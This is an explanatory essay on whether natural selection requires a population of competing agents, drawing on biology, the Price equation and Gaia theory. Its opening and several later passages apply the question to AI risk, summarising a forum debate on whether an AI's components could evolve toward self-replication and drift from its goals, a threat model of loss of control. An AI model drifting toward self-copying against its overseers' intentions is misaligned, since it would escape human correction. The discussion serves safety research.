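# Whether natural selection needs a population of competing agents, from molecules to AI systems

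## The question, and the terms it uses

Natural selection is a change in the makeup of a population that occurs because its members differ in traits that affect survival or copying, and those traits persist over time. Charles Darwin proposed the idea to explain how organisms come to suit the places they live in. Biologists now also apply it to things such as molecules and the cells inside a body, and people who work on AI safety have asked whether it will apply to AI systems. A common answer is that rival AIs would evolve but a single AI could not, because selection would have nothing to act on.

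A short version of that answer appears in a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Linda Linsefors, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, had posted a list of project ideas, including one about a hypothesis that its proponents call substrate-needs convergence. According to this hypothesis, an AI complex enough to maintain its own parts will undergo natural selection, which will push it towards copying itself, so it can't hold stably to any other goal. Linsefors thought the risk was real, but did not know whether the argument proves that a safe AI of this kind is impossible or only adds one more problem for engineers to solve.

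A commenter replied with a list of reasons why selection might never start. One was that selection needs variation, and error-correcting codes can make copying errors as rare as an engineer wants. Another was that natural selection "requires a population of 'agents' competing for resources". If there were only one AI system, the commenter argued, there would be no competition and no immediate adaptive pressure.

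Linsefors had started with the same belief but was no longer sure of it. Linsefors replied that anything smart enough to be a general intelligence is probably complex enough to have semi-independent parts, and those parts can compete with each other. In AI safety writing, a singleton is a single decision-making system that no rival can challenge. Linsefors added that an alliance of AIs could also be a singleton, since the boundary between group and individual may be less clear for AIs than for humans.

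Remmelt Ellen, who runs the programme with Linsefors and has argued for the hypothesis at length, objected to the word "agents". Ellen accepted that people often use it to describe selection among organisms, but said that selection also happens within one human body, among self-copying stretches of junk DNA, virus particles and cancer cells, and that the term loses its meaning at the scale of molecular strands. Ellen thought that the distinction between one agent and several also fails at the scale of an advanced AI. Ellen preferred to describe a population of components, which can spread singly, as when a virus replaces other code, or in packages, as when code and the hardware that stores it reproduce together.

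Ellen's argument depends partly on defining artificial general intelligence, in *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?* (2025), as a set of connected artificial components that together sense and act autonomously over many domains. If an AI is a set by definition, calling it "one system" settles very little about whether natural selection can act on it. But the definition doesn't settle the question in Ellen's favour either, because it leaves open whether the components vary, and whether some variants last longer or spread further than others.

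The commenter accepted much of this and instead hoped for a supervising AI, built to keep all other AIs and AI components from undergoing selection, much as an immune system suppresses tumours. This position is stronger than the original one because it no longer depends on how many agents there are. But the commenter pointed out that the supervisor would fail if self-replication got past it even once.

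The same puzzle came up under a later post of Ellen's, *Deconfusing AI and evolution*. A reader asked what it means for a single entity to evolve, since selection seems to require a population in which systems that can't compete die or are marginalised. Ellen called this a good point and answered that a "superintelligence" is more accurately described as a changing population of nested and connected components. In the post, Ellen also grants that a truly monolithic AI would give evolution no population to select across. Ellen and the sceptics therefore agree that selection needs a population, but they disagree about whether a single AI contains one.

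### Three claims in one sentence

The commenter's sentence joins three claims:

- Selection needs a population, meaning a set of things that vary among themselves and whose numbers can change relative to one another.
- The members of that population have to compete for resources.
- The members are agents, meaning things whose behaviour we can usefully explain by a single set of goals that they pursue.

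Each of these can be true or false independently of the others. Even if selection needs a population, its members might never compete, like two strains of bacteria with more food than either can use, and they might have no goals, like molecules in a test tube. Competition doesn't require agents. Trees in a wood compete for light, and whether a tree is an agent depends on how broadly one uses the word (the philosopher Samir Okasha has written at length on when biologists may apply it to organisms). An agent can also have no competitors, like a castaway alone on an island.

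The conclusion about a single AI also depends on a premise the commenter left out, that one system cannot contain a population. If that premise holds, the population claim is enough to exempt a single AI. Otherwise, the other two claims become important. An AI whose parts never run short of anything might still be exempt if selection needs competition for resources, and one whose parts are too simple to have goals might be exempt if selection needs agents. If selection needs neither, parts that last longer or that the system copies more often could come to outnumber the rest without competing for resources or having goals.

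"Competition" also has a weaker sense. Matthen and Ariew (2002) describe the everyday notion of fitness as an organism's overall competitive advantage, so far as heritable traits account for it. A fast-dividing strain of bacteria has this kind of advantage over a slow one even when food is unlimited, because its share of the total rises as the other's falls. In this sense, selection involves competition by definition, so saying that it requires competition adds nothing. The commenter's claim is stronger and could be wrong, because it refers to competing for resources.

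### Lewontin's conditions

Most discussions of what selection requires go back to a passage by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

1. Variation: different individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differences in fitness: the different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
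3. Heritability: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

Lewontin wrote that the population will undergo evolutionary change while these conditions hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary but offers two new formulations, so philosophers have not treated the wording as final.

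Suppose the finches on an island differ in beak size. In a dry year the small, soft seeds run out, and birds with bigger beaks can crack the hard seeds that are left. More of these birds live to breed, and their chicks tend to have big beaks too, so the average beak is bigger in the next generation. This change depends on all three conditions. If all the beaks were alike, the drought could kill half the birds without changing the mix of beaks. If beak size didn't affect which birds survived, any change in the average would be due to chance. And if chicks' beaks bore no relation to their parents' beaks, the survivors would have big beaks but their chicks would be back at the old average.

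Lewontin deliberately left the conditions general. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through genes or through culture. They also don't specify why one variant does better than another, so nothing has to be in short supply. Lewontin held that competition for a scarce resource is "not integral to the argument". In Lewontin's example of the two strains of bacteria, selection occurs in an excess of nutrient broth as long as the strains divide at different rates. Darwin had also described a struggle for life that involves no competitor, that of a plant at the edge of a desert against the drought. People probably associate natural selection so closely with competition because Darwin came to it through Thomas Malthus's essay on overpopulation.

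Lewontin's three principles use the words "population", for the thing whose members vary, and "individual", but not "agent". Lewontin allowed other terms to replace "individual". If "population" replaces it, the principles describe how one population can increase its share of a species relative to other populations. According to Lewontin, they can apply equally to genes, species, ecosystems and the molecules that preceded life.

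So Lewontin's text supports the commenter on populations, contradicts the claim about scarce resources and offers nothing in favour of agents. Lewontin says that a population will evolve while the conditions hold, which makes them sufficient. This doesn't show that they are also necessary, as *Darwin's LLMs*, a LessWrong essay that applies them to AI models, claims. If they were necessary, there could be no selection among things that last for different lengths of time but never reproduce. Lewontin's principle is general enough to cover ecosystems, but that doesn't show that ecosystems actually evolve by it. He acknowledged that biologists in 1970 had plenty of theory about selection on things other than organisms, and almost no direct verification of it.

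### Replicators, interactors, fitness and drift

In a finch population, it is easy to identify what gets copied and what lives or dies. Elsewhere the two can be different things, and biologists and philosophers have a separate word for each.

*Darwin's LLMs* quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who defined a *replicator* as "any entity in the universe of which copies are made". Genes are replicators, and so are computer files, including the file that stores a trained AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). The essay also notes that copying alone does not produce selection. A million identical copies of a file are all replicators, but they have no variation for selection to act on.

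An *interactor*, a term from the philosopher David Hull, is a thing that interacts with its environment as a single unit and whose fate determines which replicators pass to the next generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* counts individual deer as interactors, because wolves catch whole deer rather than their genes. When a wolf catches a slow deer, the genes inside it are lost too.

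A *unit of selection* is the kind of entity whose differences in fitness drive a particular case of selection. In the finches it is the bird, and in a growing tumour it is the cell. Usage of the term varies, which has caused some confusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed in 1982 to keep "units of selection" for the dispute about replicators and to call the dispute about interactors "levels of selection". Lewontin's older and looser sense suits the question about AI better, because it lets one ask what is under selection before deciding whether it is a replicator, an interactor or both.

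*Fitness* is the expected contribution that an entity or type makes to the later population, through survival, copying or both. Suppose two types are equally common, and members of one leave three surviving offspring on average while members of the other leave two. The fitter type will make up about 60% of the next generation and 69% of the one after. Because fitness is an expected contribution, a bird killed by lightning in its first week may have been as fit as any other.

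Fitness also depends on surroundings. Ellen gives the example of the gene variant that causes sickle cell disease. A single copy protects against malaria, which is a large advantage where malaria is common, but the variant mostly harms people of African descent in American cities.

*Drift* is change in a population due to chance, not to differences in fitness. For example, a population might have ten birds, five of each of two equally fit types, and produce ten offspring, each from a parent drawn at random. The chance that the offspring also split five and five is only about one in four. A type's share would typically change by about 16 percentage points in this population, and by about 1.6 points in a population of a thousand. So one type replacing another is not by itself evidence of selection, especially in a small population.

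### What depends on the answer

Some arguments for AI catastrophe assume many competing AIs. Dan Hendrycks, whom Ellen cites, uses much the same three conditions to argue that evolution among autonomous AI agents would favour selfish ones. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich doubt that this follows while people choose which AIs to keep, much as breeders choose among animals. But they agree that AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and their competition was truly Darwinian. Some hopes for safety instead assume a single dominant AI. Classical alignment research, as Linsefors calls it, aims to build one superintelligent AI with the right goals, which would then protect everyone from harmful AIs that came later. This plan requires the AI to keep its goals, which it might fail to do even without competitors if selection can act among its parts. Linsefors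 feared that it might drift towards self-replication, or that mutated parts might consume it like a cancer. Linsefors also thought that several competing AIs would be even worse. The commenter replied that a lot of people say the opposite, and that we need lots of competing AIs.

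## Selection without competition and without reproduction

Lewontin's two strains of bacteria, which divide at different rates in more broth than they can use, are a case of selection without scarcity. Biologists usually analyze such cases with the Price equation. It contains no term for food, rivals or goals, so one can use it to remove the supposed conditions for selection one at a time and see whether any selection is left.

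### The Price equation

The equation compares two collections of things, usually the parents and offspring in a population, and accounts for the difference in their average value of some trait. *The general version of Hamilton’s rule* gives a form of it that reads, partly in words:

mean fitness × change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a parent's trait value, w is its fitness (the number of offspring it leaves), and Δz is its offspring's average trait value minus its own. E is the average over all parents. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and trait, is the average of w × z minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and zero when fitness tends neither to rise nor to fall with the trait.

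The derivation starts with the next generation's average trait, in which a parent with two offspring counts twice. That average is therefore E(w × z′) divided by mean fitness, where z′ is the offspring's trait. Replacing z′ with z + Δz, subtracting the old average E(z), and multiplying by mean fitness leaves the covariance of w and z, which is E(w × z) minus mean fitness times E(z), plus E(w × Δz). Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance the selection part of the change and E(w × Δz) the transmission part.

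Suppose half of a population belongs to a fast type, whose members leave an average of 1.1 copies each, and half to a slow type, whose members leave 1.0. Let w be fitness, measured as the number of copies left, and let z be 1 for fast and 0 for slow, so that the average of z is the fast type's share. Mean fitness is 1.05. The average of w × z is 0.55, and the product of the two averages is 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.525, so the covariance is 0.025. The copies are exact, so the transmission part is zero. Dividing 0.025 by 1.05 gives a change of about 0.024, so the fast type grows from 50% of the population to 52.4%.

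Price also showed that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait. In the example, the variance is 0.25 and the slope is 0.1, so the covariance is 0.025. These two factors measure Lewontin's requirements of variation and differences in fitness, and if either were zero there would be no selection. His requirement of heritability affects the transmission part. If one in twenty copies of the fast type is slow, the transmission part is −0.0275, which slightly more than cancels the covariance. The fast type then falls to 49.8%, even though its members still leave more copies.

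Because the equation follows from definitions, it can't predict anything on its own. Van Veelen and colleagues have likened it to the footballers' joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. On Gardner's account the equation defines selection for any set of things whose proportions change, and any case of it has four elements: the units, the set they belong to, a trait, and a fitness that varies with the trait. (Actual numbers of offspring also reflect luck, so Gardner uses expected numbers when the aim is to separate selection from drift.)

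If the two types start with 1,000 individuals each and grow without limit for 20 generations, there will be about 6,700 fast individuals and still 1,000 slow ones, so the fast type makes up 87% of the total. No slow individual has run short of food or faced a competitor, and the slow type is exactly as numerous as it would have been alone. By then the covariance has fallen to about 0.011, because there is less variation left. *From episodes to populations* points out that one has to recalculate the covariance every generation, which makes it a sign that evolution is under way rather than its cause. A difference in copying rates causes the evolution here.

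### What competition adds

Darwin's "struggle for existence" included both contests between rivals and hardships like that of a plant at the edge of a desert. The geneticist Bruce Wallace later distinguished *hard* selection, in which an individual's chances depend only on its own traits and surroundings, from *soft* selection, in which the number of places is fixed and its chances depend on who else is competing for them. An exam with a set pass mark is hard, and an exam for thirty scholarships is soft. In *Making the most of clade selection*, the molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle (2016) describes an experiment that fits hard selection, though he doesn't use the term. Toprak and colleagues exposed bacteria to increasing doses of an antibiotic. At each step, the sensitive cells died from the drug, not because resistant cells had taken their food or space.

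Godfrey-Smith treats competition as a matter of degree. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he asks how much one individual's extra offspring reduce the number that others can have. In unlimited broth, they don't reduce it at all. In a full wood, where a seedling can grow up only when an old tree falls, the reduction is nearly one for one. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, writes that selection can explain where a population's new traits came from if the population scores high on most such scales, but only how common the existing traits are if its scores are middling.

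So selection doesn't require competition, but competition greatly changes the results. One difference is that rivals disappear. If the fast and slow types share a place that holds only 2,000 individuals, their shares change just as before. But after 20 generations there are about 260 slow individuals, instead of the 1,000 there would have been without that limit, and after about 80 generations there is only one.

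A lineage can take over a population without a fight over resources. *A Chemostat Model for Evolution by Persistence* (Neto and Doolittle, 2022) describes an idealised one-litre vessel of bacteria with more nutrients than the cells can use. Fresh liquid flows in and liquid containing cells flows out, keeping the number of cells at a billion. The outflow removes cells at random, so after each round of division about a quarter of the cells have two surviving daughters, half have one and a quarter have none. Eventually every cell in the vessel descends from a single ancestor, which by chance alone takes about two billion generations, twice the number of cells. A mutant with a 10% advantage could go from one cell to nearly the whole billion in about 435 generations, provided that it isn't washed out early on. The cells are arguably competing for room, since every division means that some cell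 has to leave, and this would make the selection soft. But no cell takes anything that another needs to live.

Competition also makes fitness depend on what others do. Without competition, as in unlimited broth, a fast bacterium leaves 1.1 copies however many slow ones there are. A tall trunk, however, takes wood and energy to grow, and benefits a tree overall only if neighbouring trees would otherwise shade it. If the neighbours' offspring are taller, a tree has to be taller still, and in the end every tree puts more wood and energy into its trunk but gets roughly the light it started with. Biologists call this kind of escalation an arms race. In 1973, the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen described a version among species and named it after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay where she is. As Roopnarine and co-authors summarise the idea in a critical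 review, when one species gets better at acquiring and defending resources, the species around it suffer, and they go extinct unless they keep adapting too.

People who say that selection needs competition may have these effects in mind. Bacteria under hard selection can still become very good at surviving a drug, but the drug doesn't get stronger as they adapt unless someone raises the dose.

### Selection by survival alone

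Reproduction looks harder to drop as a requirement for selection than competition, although "survival of the fittest" refers only to survival. Herbert Spencer coined the phrase in 1864. According to *The Basics of Evolution Strategies*, Darwin added it to a chapter title in the fifth edition of the *Origin* because critics had complained that "natural selection" personified nature.

The Price equation doesn't require reproduction, because an individual that survives to the end of the period can count towards its own fitness. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* defines fitness as the number of offspring at some later time, including the individual itself if it has survived. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines it as births minus deaths plus one. Without births, an individual's fitness is one if it survives and zero if it dies, so its expected fitness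 is its probability of surviving.

Take 1,000 things that never reproduce. Half are sturdy, with a 99% chance of surviving any given year, and half are fragile, with a 95% chance. In the first year, mean fitness is 0.97 and the covariance between sturdiness and fitness is 0.01, so the sturdy share rises from 50% to 51%. After 100 years, about 183 sturdy things and three fragile ones should be left, making about 98% of the survivors sturdy. The sturdy share grows even though nothing reproduces and no survivor gains from another's loss.

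Selection through differences in survival alone is called *persistence selection*. It clearly involves variation and differences in fitness. Heritability is harder to identify because a sturdy thing has no offspring, but it does stay sturdy from one year to the next. Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, suggests counting this as a form of inheritance. Like inheritance, it preserves the effect of selection, which would vanish if the survivors became sturdy or fragile at random each year.

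Some philosophers would not call persistence selection natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the example of a kindergarten class choosing among candies of different colours. The children select candies, but the candies don't belong to self-reproducing lineages, so the entry distinguishes this from natural selection. That is a decision about how to use the term, and Doolittle thinks only such a stipulation can exclude persistence selection. It's more useful to ask whether persistence selection can produce things that are well fitted to last, since producing such things is what makes natural selection interesting.

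### Aspens and clades

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard has done the most to promote the idea that fitness is about persistence. His main example, which Papale quotes, is the quaking aspen. An aspen can reproduce by seed. It also sends out underground runners, which grow into what look like new trees but are branches of one plant with a shared root system. Such a grove can live for thousands of years, and the largest is believed to cover more than 100 acres. Bouchard argues that the plant has succeeded by growing and lasting, without any increase in the number of aspens. He thinks reproduction is only one of several ways to last, and *Ecosystem Evolution is About Variation and Persistence, not Populations and Reproduction* applies the same idea to communities and ecosystems.

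Papale agrees that selection can change an aspen grove but doubts that it does so without reproduction. New trunks grow from old ones and can differ slightly from them, and the trunks that do better send out more runners. At the level of trunks or cells, this is ordinary selection among things that multiply. Godfrey-Smith says much the same about strawberry plants, which also spread by runners. The objection seems right, because the aspen example works only if making a new trunk does not count as reproduction.

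Doolittle's 2014 proposal avoids this problem. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha, 2025) describes it as a thought experiment about a population of potentially immortal things that neither reproduce nor compete directly for space or anything else. Some happen to acquire changes that improve their chances of survival. Over time, things with such changes make up a growing share of those that remain.

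Doolittle's best real candidates are clades. A clade is an ancestral species together with all its descendants, such as the beetles. It can't reproduce, because any new branch is still part of it. It can only gain species, lose them or die out. He argues that a clade is likely to last longer if its species are numerous, live in many places or have different ways of life, because a single disaster is then less likely to kill them all.

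Some fossil evidence supports this. Neto and Doolittle cite a 1986 study by the palaeontologist David Jablonski of marine clams and snails from the Late Cretaceous. In ordinary times, groups lasted longer if they had many species and if each species had a wide range. Neither trait helped in the mass extinction that ended the period, but groups that were widespread as a whole survived better. Neto and Doolittle also cite a 2020 study by Knope and colleagues of about 30,000 living and 20,000 fossil genera of marine animals. Groups whose members lived in varied ways had survived mass extinctions better than groups with many similar genera.

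A sceptic can say that the survival of clades is only a by-product of selection at lower levels. Hermida and Okasha give the example of grey squirrels driving red squirrels extinct because each grey squirrel is better at finding food. Selection among individual squirrels fully explains why the grey species outlasts the red one. Doolittle accepts that a clade made up of hardy species would be a similar case. Jablonski's result for the mass extinction supports Doolittle better, because the geographic spread of the whole clade affected its survival regardless of the ranges of its species. Clades may show that selection can act on things that don't reproduce, but they consist of species that multiply and organisms that breed, so they don't show what selection could do if nothing reproduced at any level.

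### "It's the song, not the singer"

Doolittle's other proposal, in Doolittle and Inkpen's *Processes and patterns of interaction as units of selection* (2018), is that selection can act on some recurring processes in nature. These processes persist in the way a song does, which can last for centuries although every singer dies, as long as new people learn it.

The nitrogen cycle is an example. Some microbes turn nitrogen gas into compounds that living things can use, and others turn those compounds back into gas. Arthur's *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) says the modern cycle has been running for about 2.7 billion years, though the species that carry out its steps have changed a great deal. Any microbe that can perform a step can make a living from it, so new ones keep joining the cycle. The cycle has no offspring, but organisms keep making it again, which Doolittle calls "re-production".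 He argues that the properties that help a cycle recruit species are under selection for persistence, and that more species can perform its steps than would if the cycle had not lasted.

Nutrient cycles are hard to count. Nutrients pass through a web of linked reactions, and Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, asks where one cycle ends and another begins. Hermida and Okasha add that it's hard to tell which cycles are variants of each other, and so possible rivals, and which are cooperating. This is a serious problem, because without a count we can't track changes in each cycle's share or calculate a covariance.

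Boyle suggests counting a recycling route, together with the genes of the organisms that run it, as one unit if the route has its own long-term effect on the climate or the planet's chemistry, and if that effect changes how long the route lasts. For example, when oxygen built up in the early atmosphere, versions of several cycles that depended on low oxygen gave way to versions that were stable with more of it. The rule makes some cycles countable, but it also brings back a kind of competition, since one route can displace another by changing the conditions that both depend on.

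### The sieve objection

Even where the counting is easy, persistence selection may not achieve much. Van Valen gave a simple example in 1989, reprinted in On Memetics' *Van Valen on Darwinian physics* (2016). Granite consists mostly of feldspar and quartz, with some mica. As it weathers, the feldspar and mica turn to clay, while the quartz grains stay mostly intact and wash down to the shore. The surviving grains become more resistant on average, and they form a beach. Van Valen called this natural selection, and even creative, but granted that the lack of reproduction limits how flexibly such a system can evolve.

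This kind of selection can't create anything new. Weathering, for example, leaves only grains that were already in the granite and never makes a tougher kind of quartz. Richard Dawkins calls this "one-off" selection and gives the example of waves sorting pebbles by size. Arthur borrows a similar example from the philosopher Karen Neander, in which beads fall through a stack of finer and finer sieves. The last sieve alone would have given the same result, even though the process looks like step-by-step improvement.

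More starting material helps surprisingly little. By Arthur's arithmetic, a billion random strings of letters should be enough to find a given sequence of about six letters, and a billion times as many strings should be enough to find one of only about twelve letters.

The 1,000 sturdy and fragile things have the same problem. None ever becomes better than sturdy, and their number keeps falling, with about three expected to be left after 500 years. For reasons like these, Godfrey-Smith calls selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". It can explain why a trait is common, which he calls a *distribution explanation*, but not how a complicated trait came to exist, which he calls an *origin explanation*.

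Reproduction matters to origin explanations because it replaces what selection removes. In the antibiotic experiment, a cell with slight resistance multiplies into millions of slightly resistant cells, which makes it likely that one of them will mutate to resist a higher dose. Without that multiplication, the next mutation would have to occur in the one cell that already had the first.

### Survivors that keep changing

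Doolittle replies that the survivors in his thought experiment, unlike grains of quartz, keep changing. Suppose that each year one in a thousand of the surviving sturdy things changes by chance in a way that raises its yearly survival to 99.9%. After 500 years, about 32 things should be left instead of three, and about 94% of them should be of a kind that didn't exist at the start. This process does more than sieve the original things, because chance produced a new trait and differences in survival made it common.

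The example also shows how weak the process is. Only about 45 things acquire the improvement, each must acquire it separately, and none can pass it on. The population is still shrinking. The example leaves out harmful changes, which would probably be much more common than improvements in anything complicated.

Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative mechanisms for Gaia*, tested selection by survival alone with a simple model of many biospheres that could acquire features affecting their survival. They compared these with biospheres that survived or died purely by chance, and found that selection by survival alone can raise the chance of survival. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, think the crucial question is whether the survivors change. Without change, they say, selection by survival is close to the tautology that things which last have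 properties that enable them to last. They also think it doesn't matter whether anyone calls the process Darwinian.

The population need not run out. The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat argues that a survivor could acquire the ability to reproduce, in which case ordinary natural selection could grow out of persistence selection. This would require a large population and a suitable mutation rate. Mathieu Charbonneau, another philosopher, separates what reproduction does for a population from how it does it. A population needs new members and some memory of which traits did well, but the new members needn't be the offspring of particular old ones. Papale illustrates this with Joan Roughgarden's model of animals and the microbes that live in them. Hosts with helpful microbes contribute more to the next generation, but each young host picks up its microbes at random from a common pool. Helpful combinations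 of host and microbes become more frequent even though no combination has parents. The hosts and microbes still reproduce, so the example removes reproduction only from the combinations.

Clades also get new variation from the species within them. Doolittle calls clade growth "a fire that never consumes its fuel". As rival clades die out, the surviving one can keep producing new species, any of which may have a trait that helps the clade last.

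Hermida and Okasha reject Doolittle's use of these ideas to explain the biosphere, but they agree that a good case can be made that competition is inessential to natural selection, and that selection can act on things that don't reproduce. They also allow that a trait that began as a by-product of selection among the parts can come under selection in the whole, and that selection can make a trait an adaptation just by maintaining it. The last point is a change for Okasha, who wrote in 2006 that selection on things that don't reproduce is "not very interesting" and will not lead to adaptation. He and Hermida still hold that without reproduction, selection among wholes can explain only why a trait lasts or spreads, and that the trait's origin must lie in selection at a lower level. They also hold that selection requires a population whose members vary, even when it works by survival alone,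 so they don't think it can explain a biosphere that has no others to compare it with.

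## Whether a single entity can undergo selection

The living Earth is the usual test case for selection on a single thing. In the early 1970s the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed that life and its surroundings form one system that keeps the planet habitable. Lovelock called it Gaia. Bourrat (2023) notes in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia* that the sun has brightened by 30% or more since life began, yet the Earth's temperature has stayed within the range that life can bear. Lovelock and Margulis thought it would take a miracle for this to happen by chance. They described the regulation as "by and for the biosphere", which made it sound like an adaptation.

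W. Ford Doolittle now defends the idea, but he attacked it in 1981, as did Richard Dawkins in 1982. Eyes are good at seeing because animals with worse eyes left fewer offspring, but the Earth had no rivals that regulated themselves badly, and it has never had offspring. Dawkins briefly considered whether selection among the Earth's parts could have produced this self-regulation, but doubted that anyone could make such a model work. An organism that spent resources keeping the planet habitable would lose out to neighbours that benefited without contributing.

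Doolittle has since looked for the missing population in the distant past. All known life descends from the last universal common ancestor (LUCA). LUCA was already a fairly sophisticated cell, so Doolittle argues that it must have lived among other cells whose descendants all died out. On this view, life on Earth is the survivor of a population of clades. Hermida and Okasha reply that the others must have disappeared very early, while most of the traits that Gaia theorists want to explain came much later. A population of living planets wouldn't solve the problem either, since survival alone could make self-regulating biospheres more common without explaining how this one came to regulate itself. Explaining that by selection on the Earth as a whole requires a kind of selection that acts on a single entity over time.

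### Trials in sequence

In the late 1940s the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built a machine he called the homeostat. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, when an experimenter disturbed the machine, it changed its own structure in steps until it found a behaviour that kept a critical variable within limits. The changes were random, but stable arrangements lasted longer than unstable ones, so the machine ended up stable even though it had no rivals and made no copies of itself.

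Timothy Lenton and colleagues applied the same idea to the Earth in 2018, calling it *sequential selection*. New forms of life change their environment. If they make it much worse, life dwindles until the harmful arrangement collapses, and a different one forms from the survivors. If they make it better, the arrangement lasts. These trials happen one after another, rather than side by side as in a population.

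Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, use a dice game to show that a system doesn't improve just because some of its states last longer than others. A player rolls a die, waits as many minutes as it shows, and rolls again. The average roll of a six-sided die is 3.5, but someone who walks in at a random moment will see 4.3 on average, because a six stays on the table six times as long as a one. For a die with M sides, the average seen is (2M + 1)/3. Yet the hundredth roll is no more likely to be a six than the first. A planet may likewise look stable because its stable states last longer and are therefore more likely to be observed.

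The result changes if the game has a memory. In another version, the die starts with one face and gains a face each time it shows its highest number. The expected number at time t is then (2 × ∛(6t) + 1)/3, which is about 12 after 1,000 minutes and about 120 after a million. The die keeps improving, but more and more slowly, because the top face of a many-sided die comes up rarely and high numbers mean a long wait before the next roll. The rules also guarantee that the die never loses a face, so we can't infer from the game whether a real planet would keep its gains.

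A planet might keep its gains in several ways. Arthur and Nicholson (2019), in *Selection Principles for Gaia*, suggest that dormant microbes, refuges from bad climates and gene transfer between unrelated microbes all preserve diversity through a collapse. They tested the effect of this preserved diversity in Tangled Nature, a computer model in which individuals of many species reproduce, mutate and die, and each species can help or hinder others. A few common species that support each other usually form a core, with many rare species around it. Now and then a new species breaks up the core and another core forms. Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, explains that the cores tend to improve because each upheaval starts from a more diverse stock than the one before, and a large, diverse core is harder for a newcomer to disrupt. The community therefore tends to grow, and the upheavals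 become rarer.

This model has only one biosphere, so it involves no selection among biospheres. But it does contain a population, because the biosphere consists of individuals that copy themselves with variations. The model shows that one system can improve when things inside it are evolving, which is a weaker result than showing that one system can evolve alone.

### Arthur's combination lock

In a 2026 paper, Arthur argues that *cumulative selection* does not require a population, and that natural selection in a population is only one way of doing it. Cumulative selection is a random search that keeps earlier gains and builds on them, and so finds complicated adaptations in a reasonable time.

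His model adapts an example from Dawkins. A lock has 23 wheels, each with the letters A to Z, and opens at METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, a line from *Hamlet* without its spaces. The wheels spin at random, and the time they take to spell the phrase depends on what happens to letters that are already correct. In the formulas below, L is the number of wheels, b is the number of letters on each, and p is the chance that a wrong wheel lands on its correct letter in one try, which here is 1/26.

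| What happens to correct letters | Expected number of tries | 23 letters at one try a second |
|---|---|---|
| All the wheels spin again every time | b^L | about 10^25 years |
| They stay, but only in order from the left | about L/p | about 10 minutes |
| They stay in any order | about (ln L + 0.577)/p | under 2 minutes |

The blind search succeeds only when all 23 letters come right on the same try. When the letters must come right in order, each takes about 1/p tries. The exact total, L/p − (L − 1), is slightly lower than L/p because neighbouring wheels sometimes come right together. When any order will do, any of the wrong wheels can come right on each try, so with d of them left, the next success takes about 1/(d × p) tries. Adding these waiting times from d = L down to d = 1 gives the formula with the logarithm.

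Arthur illustrates the middle case with a word puzzle, turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. If every step must be a real word, the route is HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL, and the player has to change the third letter twice. Organisms face a similar restriction because each intermediate form must be able to live. Even so, the time needed grows only in proportion to the length of the phrase.

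A bigger population is a poor substitute for keeping correct letters. With N locks spinning at random, the expected time falls from b^L to b^L/N. A trillion locks would cut 10^25 years to 10^13, which is still about 800 times the age of the universe, and each extra letter in the phrase would multiply the time by 26. Arthur uses this against "lucky Gaia", the suggestion that the galaxy has so many planets that one was bound to regulate itself by chance. By the same arithmetic, population size can't be the main reason that natural selection builds complicated things. Heredity matters more because it preserves improvements.

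Arthur concludes that an entity is subject to cumulative selection on its features if it meets three conditions:

1. The features vary randomly over time.
2. Different states of the entity last for different lengths of time.
3. The variation is slow enough that the entity does not lose its gains as fast as it makes them.

He regards Lewontin's conditions as a special case in which the entity is a whole population. In a population of finches, for example, the entity's features are the beaks of its members, and its state is the mix of beaks. If small beaks are an advantage, a mix with 90% small beaks will last longer than one with 50%. The third condition corresponds to heritability.

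### What plays the part of the lock

The short search times all depend on the assumption that a letter stays fixed once it is correct. Arthur says that evolution has no target phrase and that he uses one only to measure how hard a given result would be to reach. But the search still needs something that treats correct letters differently from wrong ones.

The lock doesn't have to keep correct letters perfectly. Suppose letters can come right in any order, but each correct wheel has a small chance of spinning again on every try. By Arthur's formula, the search for 23 letters stays cumulative as long as that chance is below about 1 in 550. At that rate, the lock would in the long run show the full phrase on about a third of tries. If the chance were ten times higher, it would show the phrase about once in 5,500 tries.

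In a population, copying preserves each useful mutation by giving it many carriers, as in the antibiotic experiment. A lone entity has no spare copies, so each improvement has to last because of what it does, even before the other improvements are in place. If a planet were stable only when 23 processes were all right together, having 22 of them right would bring no benefit, and the next collapse could randomize all 23 again. Reaching stability would then require a blind search for the full combination.

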